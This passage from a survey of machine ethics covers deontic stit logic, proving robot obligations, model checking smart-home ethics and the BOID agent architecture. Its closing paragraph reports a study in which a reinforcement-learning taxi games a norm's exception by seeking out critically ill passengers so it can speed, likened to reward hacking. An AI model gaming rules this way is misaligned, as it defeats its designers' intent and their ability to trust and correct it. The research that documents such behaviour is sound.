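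A second problem is that the expected value of an action is calculated from what the agent would believe given that it performs that action. In a variant of the example, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 on an empty stomach and refusing is worth 1, while both are worth 0 on a full stomach. Giving it is never worse, so she subjectively ought to give it. Yet Ramírez Abarca and Broersen show that she can have a doxastic duty to refuse. For example, if she thinks an empty stomach is 10% likely given that she gives the anaesthetic and 90% likely given that she refuses, the expected values are 0.2 and 0.9. But her choice cannot affect whether the patient has already eaten. Decision theorists disagree about whether one's own choice should count as evidence in this way. For a hospital machine it looks like a mistake, and designers could prevent it by requiring that beliefs about the past do not depend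 on the choice.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that this logic is decidable and that it is complete, now with three value functions. The undecidable stit logics are those that also describe what groups of agents bring about together.

### Programs that check obligations

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello had already implemented Horty's original logic, which has no operator for knowledge, in 2005. They wrote rules of proof for it in Athena, a theorem prover that a person guides. In a follow-up paper, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible under an ethical code chosen by people.

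Bringsjord and colleagues consider an intensive care unit with two robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money. Of the four ethical codes the researchers write down, only one makes it possible to prove that neither robot will do these things. The proof assumes that the robots carry out their obligations, so it tests the ethical code and would not reveal a fault in the robots' software.

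Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not yet deal with people who neglect their duties. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate. If he does, he ought to tell the patient that he is operating, and if he doesn't, he ought not to tell the patient that. If he does not operate, standard deontic logic implies both that he ought to tell the patient he is operating and that he ought not to.

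Model checking is better suited to a particular machine, because it starts from a model of that machine. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies Horty's ought to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules Intel proposed for self-driving cars. Engineers usually specify such systems in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time, for example that a car never changes lanes recklessly. But a car can have an obligation even while breaking it, and a description of what happens does not capture that. The paper expresses Intel's rules as obligations, derives undesirable consequences from them, and shows how to model-check a car's obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas continued this work in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). Deriving the undesirable consequences may be the most useful part, since testing whether a car obeys the rules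 would not reveal faults in the rules themselves.

Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, also show how to determine who is at fault. In their example, two factory robots have to lift packages together under a contract that gives a robot a second chance if it fails to help. An algorithm turns the contract into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, and combines it with models of the two robots. If the combination can reach a violation state, the label on that state identifies who is to blame. A robot is to blame if it twice does nothing while the other tries to lift, but neither is to blame if the contract contradicts itself.

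This resembles the checker that REINS planned but never built, though it covers less. Kharraz and colleagues deal only with causation, not intention or moral responsibility, and they assume both robots know the contract. The automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the contract.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof of this kind shows that a formula holds in a model. Suppose engineers assume that the delivery robot stops within one metre, but on wet leaves it needs three. They can correctly prove from their model that the robot never hits anyone, yet the real robot may still hit someone. They can reduce this risk by measuring how the robot brakes. It is harder to find out whether they have chosen the right norm.

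Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home they programmed at the University of Manchester with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. The principle can permit an action that has bad side effects, but never one that uses something bad as the means to a good result. If there is a fire at night, the house should turn on the lights so that people can see their way out. The programmers had given having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe a value of +10. The total is positive, but the lights are the means by which people escape and they have a negative value, so the principle forbids turning them on and the house does not evacuate anyone.

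Every part of this looked reasonable, and the program applied the principle correctly. Some researchers hold that a rule-based system is correct by construction if the people affected approve its values and their order of priority. Dennis and Fisher disagree, because many people would have approved this system's values and priorities.

They propose two separate checks. The first is whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly. For a robot that followed Asimov's three laws, they used model checking to test every way the laws could rank two or three available tasks. The robot broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. The second check is whether the theory gives the right answer in cases where people agree. For example, the house should evacuate its occupants in any fire, and an unmanned aircraft in trouble should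 land on a public road only if no empty field is available. Their software is public and runs these examples. The second check can only find faults in cases that somebody thought to include.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. AI models can now prove new theorems in research mathematics and write the proofs in Lean, a language in which computers check them. Such models should easily be able to prove completeness for stit logics and search for axioms that close the gap between one value function and two. They could also look for undesirable consequences in a new set of traffic rules. Anyone who had tried to write up the third coin puzzle in Lean would have noticed the slip, because a proof that refraining is optimal would have failed Lean's check.

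None of this determines how bad a death is compared with a delayed operation. An AI system could suggest values, or think of the fire at night before the house is built, which would help because Dennis and Fisher's mistake was an oversight. Even after noticing the mistake, the team that built the system could not agree on how to change it, although everyone wanted the house to evacuate. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, so that the lights themselves no longer count as bad.

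## Giving an agent moral rules and priorities

Besides a proof of what it ought to do, a robot needs a way to act on its obligations and to decide what to do when one conflicts with its plans or desires. Broersen had worked on this problem years before his papers on mens rea. Between 2000 and 2003, he, Mehdi Dastani, Joris Hulstijn and Leendert van der Torre developed the BOID, a rule-based agent architecture with four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. He returned to it in a talk in Luxembourg, *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)* (Broersen, 2020), which is largely about what is wrong with the architecture.

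### How a BOID agent decides

A BOID agent starts from observations, which it cannot overrule. Its other inputs are defeasible rules of the form "if a, then b", each belonging to one of the four components. "If it rains, the streets are wet" is a belief rule, and "if your neighbour needs help, help" is an obligation rule. Intention rules record the agent's earlier decisions, and desire rules record what it would like.

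The agent type gives every rule a priority. A rule is applicable if its condition is among the agent's conclusions so far and the opposite of its own conclusion is not. The agent then runs a loop:

1. Start with the observations.
2. Find the applicable rules that it has not yet applied.
3. Apply the one with the highest priority, and add its conclusion and whatever follows logically.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule remains.

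The resulting set of conclusions is called an extension, and a planner looks for actions that would achieve it. The formal definition omits the words "not yet applied", both in the talk and in the original paper, *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001). Without those words, the agent would keep choosing the top rule forever, because the rule remains applicable after its conclusion has been added. The paper's prose explanation makes clear that only new rules count.

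An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six in which beliefs come first, because an agent that ranks desires above beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. It may believe that it cannot get time off work and still conclude that it is going on holiday. Of these six types, a "social" agent ranks obligations above desires, a "selfish" one does the reverse, and a "stable" one ranks intentions above both. In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference and ought to keep the cost down, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A social agent then chooses a cheap hotel, while a selfish agent chooses a better one. The researchers built a prototype in the programming language Prolog so that people could try out the different types.

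### Drinking and driving

One of Broersen's examples has four rules:

- an intention to go to a party
- a desire to drive there, which applies if the agent is going
- an intention not to drink, which applies if it is driving
- an obligation to drink with its friends, which applies if it is going

His agent ranks intentions above obligations and obligations above desires. The table shows what the loop does with this ranking and what it would do if desires ranked above obligations.

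| Step | Obligations above desires | Desires above obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the party (intention) | Go to the party (intention) |
| 2 | Drink (obligation) | Drive (desire) |
| 3 | Drive (desire) | Don't drink (intention) |
| Blocked | Don't drink (intention) | Drink (obligation) |

The social agent drinks and drives, and the selfish one drives home sober. The social agent's intention not to drink has a higher priority than its obligation to drink, but the intention depends on driving, which is not among the agent's conclusions until after step 2, and the loop does not take later conclusions into account.

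Broersen is not sure that the BOID goes wrong here, but if it does, he suspects that it is missing an inference. A person who accepts "if you drive, don't drink" will also accept "if you drink, don't drive". If the social agent also had the second rule as an intention, it would drink and leave the car at home. But reversing every rule in this way would cause problems with other rules. For example, "if you help your neighbour, say that you are coming" would become "if you haven't said that you are coming, don't help".

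The original paper contains another possible remedy. The agent type can leave some rules unranked, and the agent then builds a separate extension for each way of breaking the tie and selects one. If obligations and desires were tied, the agent would produce both columns of the table and could compare the two evenings. But it would need a good way to choose between them. Broersen and colleagues list six options, such as choosing at random or preferring the extension that satisfies more desires, and say that all have drawbacks. None of the six depends on how much harm an extension would do.

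### Chisholm's paradox

The example of the surgeon, who ought to operate and ought to tell the patient so only if he does, is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In Broersen's version, you ought to help your neighbour but intend not to. You ought to say you are coming if you help, and ought not to say so if you don't.

The BOID avoids the contradiction that standard deontic logic produces here, because a rule stops being applicable once the opposite of its conclusion is in the set. What the agent does depends on its type:

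- If intentions outrank obligations, it does not help and does not say that it is coming.
- If obligations outrank intentions, it helps and says that it is coming.
- If the two are tied, it gets both of these extensions.

For the tied case, Broersen's slide lists "not help, tell" instead of "help, tell". This must be a mistake, because the only rule that leads to telling has helping as its condition, and once the agent has concluded that it will help, its intention not to help is blocked. The 2001 definition for tied rules also gives "help, tell".

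The slip affects how one should judge the example. Broersen says that the BOID is wrong in the tied case, because only "not help, not tell" is correct. An agent that announced its visit and stayed at home would clearly be wrong, but one that helps and says so is doing what it ought to have done all along. This is a mistake only if the intention not to help is treated as settled, as it is in Chisholm's original puzzle, where the person does not help. Someone building an ethical machine might well want obligations to overturn bad intentions. The agent's intentions would then be less stable, though, and the point of having intentions is that an agent does not reopen every decision whenever something new comes up.

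### Control and direction of fit

Broersen suggests two repairs. The first concerns the planner's position. The planner runs after the loop, so the agent can spend effort on goals it cannot achieve. Suppose a delivery robot with no arms finds an injured woman. Its highest-ranking obligation is to carry her to hospital, and a lower one is to stay with her and call an ambulance. The loop selects carrying, which blocks staying, before the planner determines that the robot cannot carry her. If the robot's rules are strictly ranked, there is no second extension to fall back on.

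Broersen proposes giving each proposition a "control level" that reflects what the agent has the power, opportunity and know-how to bring about. This would give the BOID a version of "ought implies can", which the logic of subjective oughts already has as an axiom. He admits that the change would need a new semantics, and that BOID thinking and logics of action such as stit "have never gone together very well". His two main proposals therefore do not yet fit together. The stit logic takes account of what an agent can do but does not produce behaviour, whereas the BOID produces behaviour without taking account of what the agent can do.

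The second repair concerns what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and if it doesn't, the belief should change. Desires, intentions and obligations are supposed to change the world to match them. Broersen illustrates why this might matter with two cases that have the same logical form:

- One group of economists predicts inflation and another predicts deflation. Both cannot be right, but either would probably lead to a downturn.
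- A student wants to study in Amsterdam and also wants to study in Utrecht. Both are not possible, but in either city it will be difficult to find a house.

The BOID treats the two cases alike. It builds two extensions for each, with the downturn in both extensions of the first case and the housing problem in both extensions of the second. But the downturn is doubtful, because each group of economists gives us a reason to think that the other is mistaken, and perhaps both are. The student can safely expect a housing problem, at least if she goes to one of the two cities, because wanting to live in Utrecht is no evidence against wanting to live in Amsterdam.

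Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, note that someone can want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without wanting the pain. The basic BOID, though, puts "dentist" and "pain" in the same extension, which goes to the planner. A surgical robot that intends to operate and expects bleeding would likewise pass on both "operate" and "bleeding", without marking "bleeding" as a prediction. Broersen wants to label each proposition with its direction of fit and then define rationality constraints on the labelled extensions. An obvious constraint would be never to plan for something the agent only believes.

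### Making the reasons for a priority explicit

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, build direction of fit into the rules. In their revised architecture, the agent applies its rules for obligations and desires backwards from a purpose, as in "in order to save a life, you ought to help". Suppose an agent is on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, and sees a drowning child. In the original BOID, a programmer would rank helping the child above meeting the friend and leave the reason unstated. In the new version, the agent ranks saving a life above keeping promises, works back from that purpose to adopt a new intention to help the child, and demotes its intention to have lunch.

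The formal definitions use priority numbers inconsistently. Pandžić and colleagues demote the lunch by setting its priority number to 0, and they treat higher numbers as more important when they compare saving a life with keeping a promise. But the part of the system that turns intentions into goals still applies the lowest number first, as in the original BOID. If the new intention has a positive number, an agent that followed the definitions exactly would go to lunch. Reversing one comparison in the loop corrects the error, which running the example on a computer would have revealed.

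This work was part of "Empowering Human Intentions through Artificial Intelligence", a project Broersen led from 2021 to 2024. According to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. ir. Jan Broersen*, the project studied how AI could help people with weakness of will, for example by learning a person's habits and reporting which ones stand in the way of their goals. A smoker who wants to quit might otherwise ask friends for reminders. This is easier than machine ethics because the user supplies the goals, and the system does not have to determine whether they are good.

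### Where the morality comes from

An agent that always puts its obligations first is only as ethical as those obligations. Broersen locates the "moral source" of a BOID agent in its obligation rules, and so ultimately in the programmer who wrote them. He does not think a rule such as "help your neighbour" is general enough to be a true moral source, because somebody would have to write a similar rule for every other situation.

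He also wonders whether the BOID violates Hume's principle that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, since it takes in observations and produces goals. It probably doesn't, because the step from "your neighbour needs help" to "help" relies on an obligation rule, which already contains an ought. But the programmer supplies that rule. In the drowning child example, the programmer also supplies the priority of lives over promises, so the agent can explain why it helps but not why lives matter more.

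Broersen suggests adding a component for general moral principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but he does not formalise any of them. The component would face the difficulty that Prakken found with "reasonable excuse". Suppose a robot has one wheelchair ramp and two people waiting. Fairness might mean serving whoever came first or whoever needs the ramp more urgently, and the robot cannot act until somebody decides which. A principle general enough to cover every situation needs further rules to settle any of them, so the component might bring back the long list it was meant to replace.

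Broersen also worries that a logic may commit its users to an ethical theory whether or not they want one. He classes deontic stit logic as consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their outcomes. This fits Horty's ought, which compares the values of histories, although those values can also measure how well a history complies with rules. He classes prioritised default logic, which the BOID resembles, as rule consequentialist. This is less convincing, because rule consequentialists justify a rule by the good results of people generally following it, and the BOID does not represent the reason for a rule. A programmer could include "don't lie" because lying has bad effects or because it is wrong in itself, and the loop would run the same way.

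Broersen also asks whether a machine must have feelings to attribute them to others, and whether logicians can build agents only for legal contexts and not for ethical ones. One advantage of law is that legislatures and courts have the authority to settle the rules, so the programmer does not have to be the source of the moral rules. Law is still not easy to automate, as the case of the applicant who spent a week in hospital shows.

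### When the context changes

Even a good set of rules and values can fail when circumstances change. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart home that switches off lights to save electricity. Having the lights off is worth 1. In the evening, poor visibility is worth −10, so switching them off has a total value of −9 and the house leaves them on. At night, when people are asleep, poor visibility is worth 0, so switching them off has a total value of 1 and the house does so. No single value for poor visibility gives the right result at both times.

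They solve this by attaching a condition, called a guard, to each set of changes. For example, when the guard "night" is true, the system updates its values before reasoning about what to do. This method works with different ethical theories. One version uses Kant's principle that nobody should be used merely as a means. In that version, the house turns on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps their presents, but not while the parent watches television, because only the presents benefit the children.

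Dennis and colleagues then used model checking to examine every possible sequence of contexts, and proved that the house always tries to evacuate people if it believes there is a fire. They require that contexts that can occur together never assign different values to the same thing, but this would not catch an omission. Suppose the night context sets the value of being able to see to 0, and the designer of a fire context forgets to mention seeing. The two contexts are consistent, but in a fire at night the house will give no weight to whether people can see.

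Each rule in the BOID has a condition, which is a kind of guard, but the BOID's priorities are the same in every situation. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace these fixed priorities with rules about priorities, so that, for example, obligations would outrank desires only in some situations.

### Learning the weights and the rules

If programmers cannot list every rule, the machine might learn some of them. The final report on REINS, published by CORDIS, proposes two kinds of learning. A system would adjust the weights of its moral rules in response to feedback from the people around it, and it would learn new rules by inductive logic programming, which derives explicit rules from positive and negative examples.

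Suppose a delivery robot has the rule "if the pavement is crowded, wait". People approve of this except when the robot is blocking an ambulance crew, so a learner using inductive logic programming adds the exception "unless an ambulance crew needs to pass". From examples of giving way to a wheelchair user and to someone with a pram, it might also derive the more general rule "give way to anyone who cannot easily step aside", if its vocabulary includes that concept. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) argues that logics which allow for exceptions suit ethics, and that inductive logic programming does not need the huge numbers of examples that statistical methods do. People can also read the learned rules and reject them.

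Yet in the 2020 talk, Broersen warns that learning rules from examples leads to "moral relativism". He does not explain, but presumably he means that a system given examples from a slave-owning society would learn that slavery is acceptable. Writing that lesson as a symbolic rule would make the mistake easier to notice but would not correct it. The weights have the same problem, since people who approve of cruelty will give feedback that favours it.

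The two positions are compatible if learning has limits. People could fix certain principles in advance, let the system learn exceptions and weights from feedback, and reject any learned rule that conflicts with the principles. Because the rules are symbolic, a theorem prover could search for such conflicts. The robot might then learn how long to wait on a crowded pavement, but not that it may push past people who look poor. This approach needs a formal account of fairness, which Broersen has not provided. It also leaves some relativism, because the people who write the principles grew up in particular communities, but others can at least dispute principles that are written down.

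Joris Graff, one of Broersen's doctoral students, has worked out part of such a design. *Decision-makers without Reasons* (Graff, 2026) develops a "numeric default logic" that assigns numbers to rules and propositions, so that reasons can add up. If one rule with a weight of 5 favours an action and two rules with a weight of 3 oppose it, the two together can outweigh the one. In the BOID, a higher-ranking rule always overrides lower-ranking ones, however many there are. Graff also uses the similarity between his logic and a neural network to sketch how a system could learn the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the system's errors. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, the moral rules stay fixed, and human input determines how much each one counts in a given situation.

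Graff doubts that this would produce a generally moral machine. He argues that AI systems can't see which features of a situation matter morally, a skill nobody has written down as rules, and so people can trust them only in limited domains. This is a serious problem for a system that receives its facts as propositions, because someone must already have decided which facts to include. It is less clearly a problem for current language models, which often pick out morally relevant details from an ordinary description, though not reliably enough to show that they have this skill.

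Van der Torre, who helped to develop the BOID, has supervised a project that goes further in combining rules with learning. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Symbolic advisers represent the views of different stakeholders and determine whether a norm applies in the current situation by weighing arguments, including exceptions and exceptions to exceptions. For example, speeding might be forbidden unless a passenger is critically ill, but forbidden outside a school even then. Alcaraz tests the agent in simulated taxi environments, tracking its rewards and violations during training. A separate algorithm extracts the reasons for and against applying a norm from data, so that people do not have to write them all by hand.

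While building the system, Alcaraz came across a problem he calls norm avoidance, which resembles reward hacking. The agent can game the norms, behaving in ways its designers did not expect without breaking a rule. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed with a critically ill passenger on board might learn to seek out such passengers so that it can drive fast. The rule is explicit and the advisers apply it correctly, but the agent has learned to use the exception to get its reward. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance but leaves formal guarantees for future work.
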